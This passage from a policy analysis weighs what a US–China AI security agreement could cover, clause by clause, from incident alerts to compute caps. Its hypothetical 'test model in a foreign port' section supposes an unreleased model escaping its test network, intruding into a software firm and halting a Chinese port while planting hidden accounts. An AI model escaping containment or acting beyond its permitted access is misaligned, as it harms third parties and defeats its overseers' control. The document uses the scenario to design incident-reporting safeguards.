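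The government also has informal influence. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the US has more power to restrain its companies than the written rules give it. But secret pressure is difficult to offer in a negotiation, because China could not see whether the US was applying it, and a company might challenge it in court or refuse to comply. Anthropic has already fought publicly with the Pentagon over the military use of its models.

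China's government can promise more because it has a way to delay a public release. Generative AI services need clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, which requires security assessments of the large models behind them. However, the regulator also enforces political censorship, and a model can satisfy rules about political content and still be very good at hacking.

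China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in a contest, is more optimistic. It points out that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries build frontier models, so officials can summon their leaders by name. Tariffs and export controls, by comparison, had to influence tens of thousands of exporters, many of whom found ways around them. The small number of developers is an advantage for rules on testing or incident reports, but it matters much less for open-weight models that companies have already released.

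AI companies can want more international coordination than the US and Chinese governments do. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the US to coordinate with China to slow AI development. Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that on the same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the companies' calls by warning against "fear-mongering".

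### Expertise without authority

The Asia Society's analysis, written before the September agreement, argues that weak institutions may be a more immediate constraint than distrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power over their release, and more powerful officials lack the specialists to judge the risks.

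The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the US government's deepest expertise in testing these models. It is not a regulator, and it depends on voluntary arrangements with companies. In April the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

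The NSA has more influence and can run classified tests, but it spies on China, which makes it an awkward partner for Chinese engineers. Another problem is that the June order creates a classified test to decide which models are dangerous enough for special review. An agreement with China would need a threshold that both governments could read.

The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and no tradition of AI work. More recently, VandeHei reports, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". This could bring expertise and authority closer together inside the US government, but it would place them in an intelligence office that China has good reason to distrust.

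China's expertise is spread across universities and state-backed laboratories. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does not test models itself. The table shows how the main tasks are divided.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI, with the NSA for classified hacking tests | Research institutes, including members of the association |
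| Delaying a release | No agency with clear general authority | Cyberspace Administration, through registration |
| Defending networks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA | Ministry of Public Security and the national emergency response team |
| Negotiating | Treasury | Vice-premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry, with the foreign ministry |

China's negotiators also have limited control over other parts of the state. The foreign ministry, for example, lacks the rank to direct the security services or the army. One of the main Chinese laboratories, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

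The gap helps explain why the two governments announced an incident channel in September but had not published its rules by December. It explains the failure in Geneva less well. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy officials who wanted relief from export controls. China had capable AI researchers it could have sent in 2024, so its choice of delegation seems to reflect what it wanted to discuss more than a shortage of expertise.

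Governments can also work around the gap by starting, as Xiao suggests, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who would not need authority over the whole AI industry. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3 together, which shows that technical bodies can do useful work across borders without regulatory power, although the American and British governments already trusted each other.

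### Chips and accusations

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has sought relief from these controls since the first talks. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* think Beijing will use safety talks as a pretext for complaining about chips. But if American officials present the controls as a security measure, they should expect China to raise them in security talks.

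Trading chips for safety promises would be risky for the US because it could not easily take the chips back, while China could break its promises at any time. More chips would also let Chinese developers train stronger models and run more hacking agents. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the US should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. China Books Review proposes a different exchange: if Beijing showed restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to check the code of a few important Chinese companies. That would strengthen Chinese defences without giving China the chips or the model, though the companies would have to show their code to a foreign competitor.

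Chips are already part of the wider bargaining. Around the time of the May summit, the US cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. Bessent, who was leading the AI talks, said that the decision was up to the Commerce Department and that he knew nothing about it. If so, he did not control the concession China wanted most.

Retaliation continued after the summit. *美财长大放厥词* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that in June Beijing put ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies, on an export control list. Beijing also barred 46 American companies from government purchases because the Pentagon had labelled Chinese technology firms as military-linked.

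Each side also accuses the other's AI companies of wrongdoing. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, American officials debated whether Chinese companies had copied American models' abilities by training on their answers. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese government database then described a flaw in Claude as a backdoor, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, Xiao reports.

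Accusations about cyberattacks are even harder to keep out of the talks. A model's country of origin is weak evidence of who used it in an attack. For example, the suspected Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used an American model. But many of the best open models are Chinese, so criminals will often choose them, and American politicians may wrongly blame China for the attacks. Chinese officials could also wrongly blame the United States for an intrusion by an American model.

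Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. That commitment would be easier to make than to keep, because American law enforcement and trade agencies do not plan their cases around the Treasury's meetings. It would also give each side a reason to schedule talks whenever it expected a penalty. A more practical step would be to let the officials who run the incident channel keep working when sanctions interrupt the rest of the dialogue.

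## What a deal could cover, clause by clause

Rivalry, espionage and weak agencies rule out some promises between the United States and China, but not all. Specialists who favor talks disagree about how much the two governments should attempt. Their proposals range from exchanging advice to halting frontier AI development.

### How much to attempt

The most cautious proposal is *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. It supports regular talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels. It warns against formal frameworks and binding commitments, which finance ministries may want because they look like results from a summit.

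MacCarthy and Schonander propose that officials and engineers compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. They reject a binding treaty, and even shared norms, as goals for the talks. Their precedent is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the governments negotiated only when and how to announce it, because each already wanted that policy for its own reasons.

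Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. American officials could not take a Chinese assurance on trust, but they would learn from a long technical conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that parallel action might not be enough.

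Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants a mechanism for managing crises. It would include agreed red lines on AI-enabled hacking, model theft and use by non-state groups.

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a deal setting modest limits on both countries' AI is unattainable for now and would be impossible to verify. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless present him as an advocate of such limits. He wants narrow safety talks combined with tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then have more reason to accept limits that also applied to the US. But a longer lead could have the opposite effect. China Books Review argues that the further behind China believes it is, the more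 it stands to gain from sabotage.

Others want to slow AI development itself. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US to support international efforts to "pace" AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to begin by defining a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes furthest and proposes a halt that could last decades.

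Much of this dispute is about how little time there is. The modest proposals assume that governments can build confidence before a disaster, while supporters of a slowdown doubt it. The speed at which models beat AISI's ranges in 2026 supports the doubters, but a secret model is just as hard to find when time is short. Parallel action works for promises that each country would keep anyway, but it is much weaker when a promise would lose a company customers unless its rivals made the same one.

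The case for a deal depends on what the governments promise. Seven possible clauses differ in whether both sides would gain, whether either could detect a breach, what a government that complied would lose if the other cheated, and whether an earlier agreement offers a model.

### Incident alerts

The United States and China both have networks that a stray AI agent could damage, so both would gain from warnings. The idea also has support in Chinese state media. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) quotes Fred Teng, the head of an institute for US–China relations, who wants emergency channels for AI-enabled attacks on critical systems. He calls such cooperation "responsible self-protection".

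A government that failed to send an alert might escape notice unless the victim traced the agent. But the honest side would lose little, since it could stop sending alerts or keep sending them to lower the risk of retaliation. The 1971 and 1986 agreements on nuclear accidents are good models for the duty to send alerts.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body to define incidents, exchange routine information, set alert procedures and review each incident afterwards. The proposal draws on the maritime consultations that the two countries began in 1998. Those talks did not prevent dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, so they are better evidence that such meetings can continue than that they change behaviour.

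The September texts leave out the working details. A clause that supplied them could read as follows:

1. Trigger. A government sends an alert when it has reason to believe that an AI system run from its territory, or by one of its companies, has entered or disrupted a network in the other country, or is about to, and that the government did not order this. It does not wait to learn the cause. Either government may also ask the other about a suspected incident.
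2. Deadline. The first alert goes out within two hours of the government learning of the incident, an update within 24 hours and a full account within 30 days. Each government requires its AI developers to report such incidents to it within two hours of discovery. The recipient acknowledges an alert or inquiry within 30 minutes and answers an inquiry within four hours, even if only to say that it is still investigating.
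3. Contact point. Each government names one office that defends civilian networks, staffs it at all hours and authorises it to reply without political approval. The two offices exchange a test message every week.
4. Protected information. The alert states what happened, which internet addresses the system used, how to block it and whether it is still running. The sender may withhold the model's weights, customers' names and intelligence sources. It may also withhold how an exploit works, if it offers another way to stop the harm and tells the software's maker about the flaw. The recipient may use the alert only to protect networks. Sending one does not admit legal responsibility.

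The trigger's first sentence ends by excluding espionage, because neither government would report its own spying. If the clause required such reports, both governments would learn to ignore it.

The deadlines are strict by existing standards. EU rules give operators of important networks 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The International Health Regulations also allow 24 hours, starting once a government has assessed an outbreak. Those periods are too long when an agent can take over a company network in fifteen hours. The EU's AI Act tells developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which leaves the acceptable delay open to dispute.

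The European Commission has said a report under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says this may not hold in practice. Without such protection, company lawyers would have good reason to delay reporting. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and China's national computer emergency response team would be natural contact points.

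### A test model in a foreign port

Suppose an American laboratory tests an unreleased model over a weekend. The model escapes its test network and breaks into a firm that makes scheduling software for ports. Six hours later it reaches a container port in eastern China and corrupts the database that assigns containers to cranes, so the cranes stop. The port also supplies the Chinese navy, which is exercising near Taiwan at the time.

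An hour later, Chinese defenders trace the intrusion to rented servers in a third country, but they can't tell whether a person or a model is in control. Without the clause, Beijing would probably summon the American ambassador while its military considered whether the attack was the start of a larger operation. Under the clause, the Chinese office instead sends an inquiry at hour eight. The American office acknowledges it within 30 minutes and asks developers to check their tests. At hour eleven the laboratory finds matching records, shuts the model down and reports the incident. The alert reaches Beijing at hour twelve, within the four-hour limit.

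The port has been idle for six hours despite the clause, and the laboratory noticed its own accident only because China asked, so the right to ask is as important as the duty to report. Under a system that relied on the developer alone, Beijing might not have known the cause for days.

China would still have to decide whether to believe the alert. If the American office announced the minute at which the laboratory would cut the model off, and the Chinese saw the traffic stop then, that would prove only that Americans controlled the agent, which would also be true in a deliberate attack. A list of every account and hidden entry point the agent had created would be better evidence, because an attacker would lose access by handing it over. Chinese defenders could confirm each item, but not that the list was complete.

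The software flaw would be harder to agree on, because other ports use the same product and American intelligence might want to keep the flaw secret. Under the clause, the US could withhold the exploit from Beijing but would have to report the flaw to the software's maker. The port could disable the vulnerable login service until a fix arrived.

The clause has limits. If an American spy agency had run the operation, the contact office might not know about it and could unknowingly mislead Beijing by denying it. If a gang had used a downloaded model, neither government might have anything to report. Beijing would still learn from the exchange that no known American test matched the attack, and investigators could concentrate on the rented servers. The clause also doesn't cover compensation, so the port's owner would have to seek it separately.

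### Shared methods for testing hacking ability

Good tests help each country recognise a dangerous model before someone uses it to attack that country's hospitals. Hass and Chan give another reason to coordinate in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* If one country's models refuse a request and the other's comply, criminals will use the ones that comply. Chan calls this problem "safety arbitrage".

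A method for measuring hacking skill can be dangerous because it can also improve that skill. A developer can train a model on a cyber range that scores attacks automatically, having the model attempt thousands of attacks and reinforcing whatever works. Sheehan suggests comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

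RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety technology can encourage more dangerous behaviour. American officials decided against giving Pakistan electronic locks for its nuclear weapons, partly because better control might have led Pakistan to keep the weapons ready for launch. By the same reasoning, a military with better control over its hacking agents might use them more often.

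The two governments could limit this risk by sharing their test methods and keeping the targets secret. They could agree on how many tokens a model may use, how to detect leaked answers, which records to keep and how to check that a test measures a model's full ability. They already have some material to compare. According to the Asia Society, China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 includes a system for grading risks and covers the misuse of AI for hacking. The US Energy Department's laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024.

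China would want the exchange to go both ways. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China supports sharing evaluation methods but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into American frameworks. Chinese researchers also argue that proper testing requires access to the model. The Asia Society notes that Washington could easily interpret this as a demand for American technology. Starting with open-weight models, which either side can download, would avoid that dispute.

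A government could still test its closed models badly or hide the results. The honest side would then have given away some knowledge of testing but kept its models and exploits. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites as a precedent American and Soviet work on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. But those specialists were preparing to verify treaties, whereas AI testers could develop an agreed method and then find that neither government intended to use it to limit anything.

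### Protecting model weights

At a discussion of AI and hacking reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants worried that security at frontier AI companies had not kept up with the growing strategic value of their models' weights. The US and Chinese governments both want to keep frontier models from terrorists and criminals, but the US has more to protect because most of China's leading models are already open.

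A clause could require each government to set minimum security standards for its AI developers, covering who may handle model weights, how much data may leave the building and how quickly a theft must be reported. The 1980 convention on the physical protection of nuclear material, to which the US and China both belong, is a reasonable precedent. It sets protection levels for material in international transport, and a 2005 amendment extended its duties to domestic storage and use. The convention rests on the idea that poor security in one country endangers everyone, which is also true of poor security for AI models.

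Outsiders would rarely notice poor security before a theft, and often not even afterward. But if one government protected its models and the other did not, the only risk to the first would be that criminals would steal the other's models.

A promise not to steal weights would be much weaker. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking shows how easily a government can claim that a theft served national security, and a frontier model has obvious military uses. Intelligence services might also oppose sharing the best security methods, because those methods would keep out their own spies.

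### Delaying the release of open-weight models

A permanent ban on releasing capable open models would be hard to agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake even to press China on this in safety talks, because Beijing would see it as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies. A ban would also conflict with American policy. The Center for American Progress reports that the US exempted Chinese open models from the voluntary reviews it set up in June for frontier models. American closed models therefore face more restrictions in the US than Chinese open ones.

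A temporary delay is more realistic. China Books Review proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model is clearly more capable than existing ones. The US would accept the delay while it was ahead, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. During the delay, the developer could let software makers and network defenders in both countries use the model to find flaws.

If the delay lasted 90 days and nothing else changed, the current gap of four to seven months between closed and open models would grow to about seven to ten months. Defenders could use the extra time to write and install fixes. The delay should apply to any release that gives the public the new hacking ability, whether through downloads or an online service. Otherwise, American companies could sell the ability while their Chinese competitors waited to release it.

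This is the easiest of the seven promises to check, because everyone would see a breach on the day it happened. But the damage would be permanent. Nobody could recall the model, and companies on the side that kept the promise would already have lost customers. A developer in a third country could have the same effect without breaking any promise, so the US and China could not make the clause work alone.

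Many security researchers already delay publishing the flaws they find, often giving the software's maker 90 days to fix them first. This works partly because researchers gain credit for waiting. An AI company that waits may lose its market to competitors, so a government would have to require every developer to delay.

### Repairing software that both countries use

Chinese and American banks, hospitals and power companies use many of the same open-source programs, browsers and network devices. When one country's model finds a flaw in them, fixing it protects both countries. A clause could require government agencies to report serious flaws to the maker by default, and require both governments to fund engineers who help open-source projects write fixes.

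The agreement should require each report to go to the software's maker rather than to a rival government, which could exploit the flaw before a fix was ready. Even this would be difficult in China. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used in many business systems, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with the company for failing to tell the ministry promptly. Chinese researchers would need clear permission to follow the new rule, and foreign makers would want assurance that Chinese officials were not using early reports for attacks.

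A duty to report every security flaw would favour governments that cheat. A government that secretly kept its best zero-days would probably not be caught until it used one, and perhaps not then, while an honest rival would have given up its own exploits. The UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities avoids this problem by leaving governments free to decide what to do with the flaws their spies find.

AI may weaken the case for keeping software flaws secret. If both countries have models that search the same programs, each is more likely to find the flaws the other has found, so secrecy is a less certain advantage. Each government might then fix more flaws out of self-interest. Funding repairs requires even less trust, because each side can see the finished code and benefits from it even if the other is hiding flaws.

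### Attacks on infrastructure and human approval

A ban on attacking named kinds of infrastructure would protect people in both the US and China. China Books Review calls for the US to restate that Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure cross a red line, and to promise not to carry out such attacks itself. A short list, such as hospitals, drinking water and the safety systems of nuclear power plants, would be easier to defend than one covering sixteen sectors.

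The ban should cover attacks by any means. If it covered only those run by AI, an attacker could claim that a person had been in control, and investigators would struggle to disprove it. A ban limited to AI would also imply that a hospital attack was more acceptable when a person carried it out. A clause specific to AI could add a duty to instruct agents to stay out of protected systems and to stop if they entered one by mistake.

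Victims would see the damage but might not be able to prove who caused it. A government that kept the promise while the other broke it would give up little of military value. A ban on preparing attacks would require governments to give up much more and would be nearly impossible to check. Neither government seems ready for one. Just Security cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos in offensive operations. A presidential memorandum has since ordered a programme in which approved private companies would conduct government-controlled cyber operations against foreign criminal groups.

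A public promise not to attack hospitals would at least make an attack more embarrassing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how leaders can "tie their hands" in this way, and why it may fail. Later leaders may have different intentions, and a country that becomes much more powerful may care less about its reputation. The paper is about the fear that a country with far superior AI could threaten another's survival, but both weaknesses would also affect a promise about hospitals.

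The alternative is to allow AI-run operations but require a human decision. This requirement may be weak in practice if one person oversees many agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a setting in which about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety AI agents each. If each of ninety agents requested approval every ten minutes, one person would face 540 requests an hour and have less than seven seconds for each. The clause would need to specify what a person must approve. A useful minimum would be each new target network and any action that could interrupt a service.

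If a deal required human approval for cyberattacks, nobody outside the attacking organisation could see whether a person had given it, and the side that waited for approval would be slower. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the obvious precedent, but McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one". He doubts that Washington and Beijing would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Chan also expects neither to accept binding limits on military AI at this stage. Requiring approval could still reduce accidents within each military, so both have a reason to adopt it even if they can't check each other's compliance.

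### A cap on capability

A cap on models' hacking skill would address the source of the danger, but Finke notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that holds up when developers try to get around it. Most proposals therefore limit computing power. The draft treaty on superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would also allow no more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips outside monitored sites.

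These numbers fit together. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. To reach the prohibited level, they would need:

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

A small hidden site would reach the lower threshold in about eighteen days, so it could carry out a run that needed approval. But it could hardly train a model at the prohibited scale before its hardware was out of date.

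The treaty would do less to prevent hacking, because it would stop the training of more advanced models but leave existing ones in use, and GPT-6.2 Astra can already take over a hardened network. Better tools could also make an existing model more dangerous, so the draft restricts some AI research. Governments would then have to monitor what researchers work on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

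Whether both countries would gain from a cap depends on its level and timing. A cap near the American frontier would favour China, while a much lower one would require both countries to give up models they already use. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. The US could lose its lead in AI if China cheated, and Chinese leaders would fear being left permanently behind if the US cheated.

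The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each member's battleships, which spies could count. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build more cruisers. AI developers under a cap on training would have a similar incentive to improve whatever the cap didn't cover.

### How the clauses compare

The table treats the infrastructure ban and the approval rule separately because outsiders could see only one kind of breach.

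| Clause | Do both sides gain? | Can the other side see a breach? | What the honest side loses if the other cheats | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Yes | Only if the victim traces the agent | Little | Nuclear accident agreements of 1971 and 1986 |
| Shared testing methods | Yes, if targets stay secret | Partly, on open models | Some knowledge of testing | US–Soviet work on verification |
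| Protection of weights | Yes, though the US has more to protect | Rarely | Little | Convention on protecting nuclear material |
| Delay before open-weight release | Yes, if closed models wait too | Yes, at once | Customers and the benefit of the delay | Deadlines for publishing software flaws |
| Disclosure and repair of flaws | Yes, but spies lose tools | Not until someone uses a hidden flaw | Its own exploits | UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities |
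| No attacks on named infrastructure | Yes | The damage, but often not the attacker | Little | UN infrastructure norm |
| Human approval | Yes, through fewer accidents | No | Speed | Nuclear statement of 2024 |
| Cap on capability | Depends on the level and timing | Not for secret models | Possibly its position in AI | Washington Naval Treaty |

### Joining, revising and leaving

These differences are a strong argument against putting everything into one treaty. The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years, with technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. Governments could start using the alert clause as soon as their contact offices had passed a test, without waiting for agreement on model releases. Other countries could join once they had staffed their own contact offices.

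A limit on releases needs a different rule for when it takes effect, because it fails if a major developer stays out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, faced the same problem. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. An AI agreement could likewise take effect only once it covered, say, the developers of nine of the ten most capable open-weight models. No company would then have to delay a release while most of its rivals carried on.

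The Montreal Protocol also lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without ratifying a new treaty each time. An AI agreement could allow similar revisions by keeping the lasting promise in its main text and putting the names of tests, scores and waiting periods in a technical annex. Specialists would review the annex every three months, and also within two weeks after a serious incident or after a model beats the hardest agreed test. Their governments would still have to approve any change.

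Finke suggests a much slower schedule for a cap on computing power. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the limits. Members could then extend the agreement by two years. Five years is reasonable for building an organisation but far too long to leave a hacking threshold unchanged, given the pace of progress in 2026.

Thresholds could therefore expire after six months unless governments renewed them. Otherwise, an outdated test could remain in force because nobody could agree on a replacement. The drawback of fixed expiry dates, as Finke points out, is that developers can prepare to resume the restricted work and lobby against renewal. The duty to send alerts needs no expiry date, because it does not depend on how capable the latest model is.

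Finke's four-month notice period for leaving a cap is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. A clause that delays releases must require notice at least as long as the delay. If a government could leave with 30 days' notice, a company facing a 90-day wait could ask it to withdraw. For an alert line, a year's notice would be better, because a government is most likely to leave during a crisis, when the line would be most useful.

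The text should also cover what happens if a government suspends its withdrawal and later revives it. In 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by restarting the full notice period whenever a government revives a suspended withdrawal.

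Leaving one clause should not cancel the others. A dispute over open-weight models would then leave the alert offices working, whereas in 2022 a dispute over Taiwan led Beijing to suspend military dialogues. The limits on using protected information should still bind a government after it leaves. Otherwise, each side would omit from its alerts anything that a former partner could later use against it.
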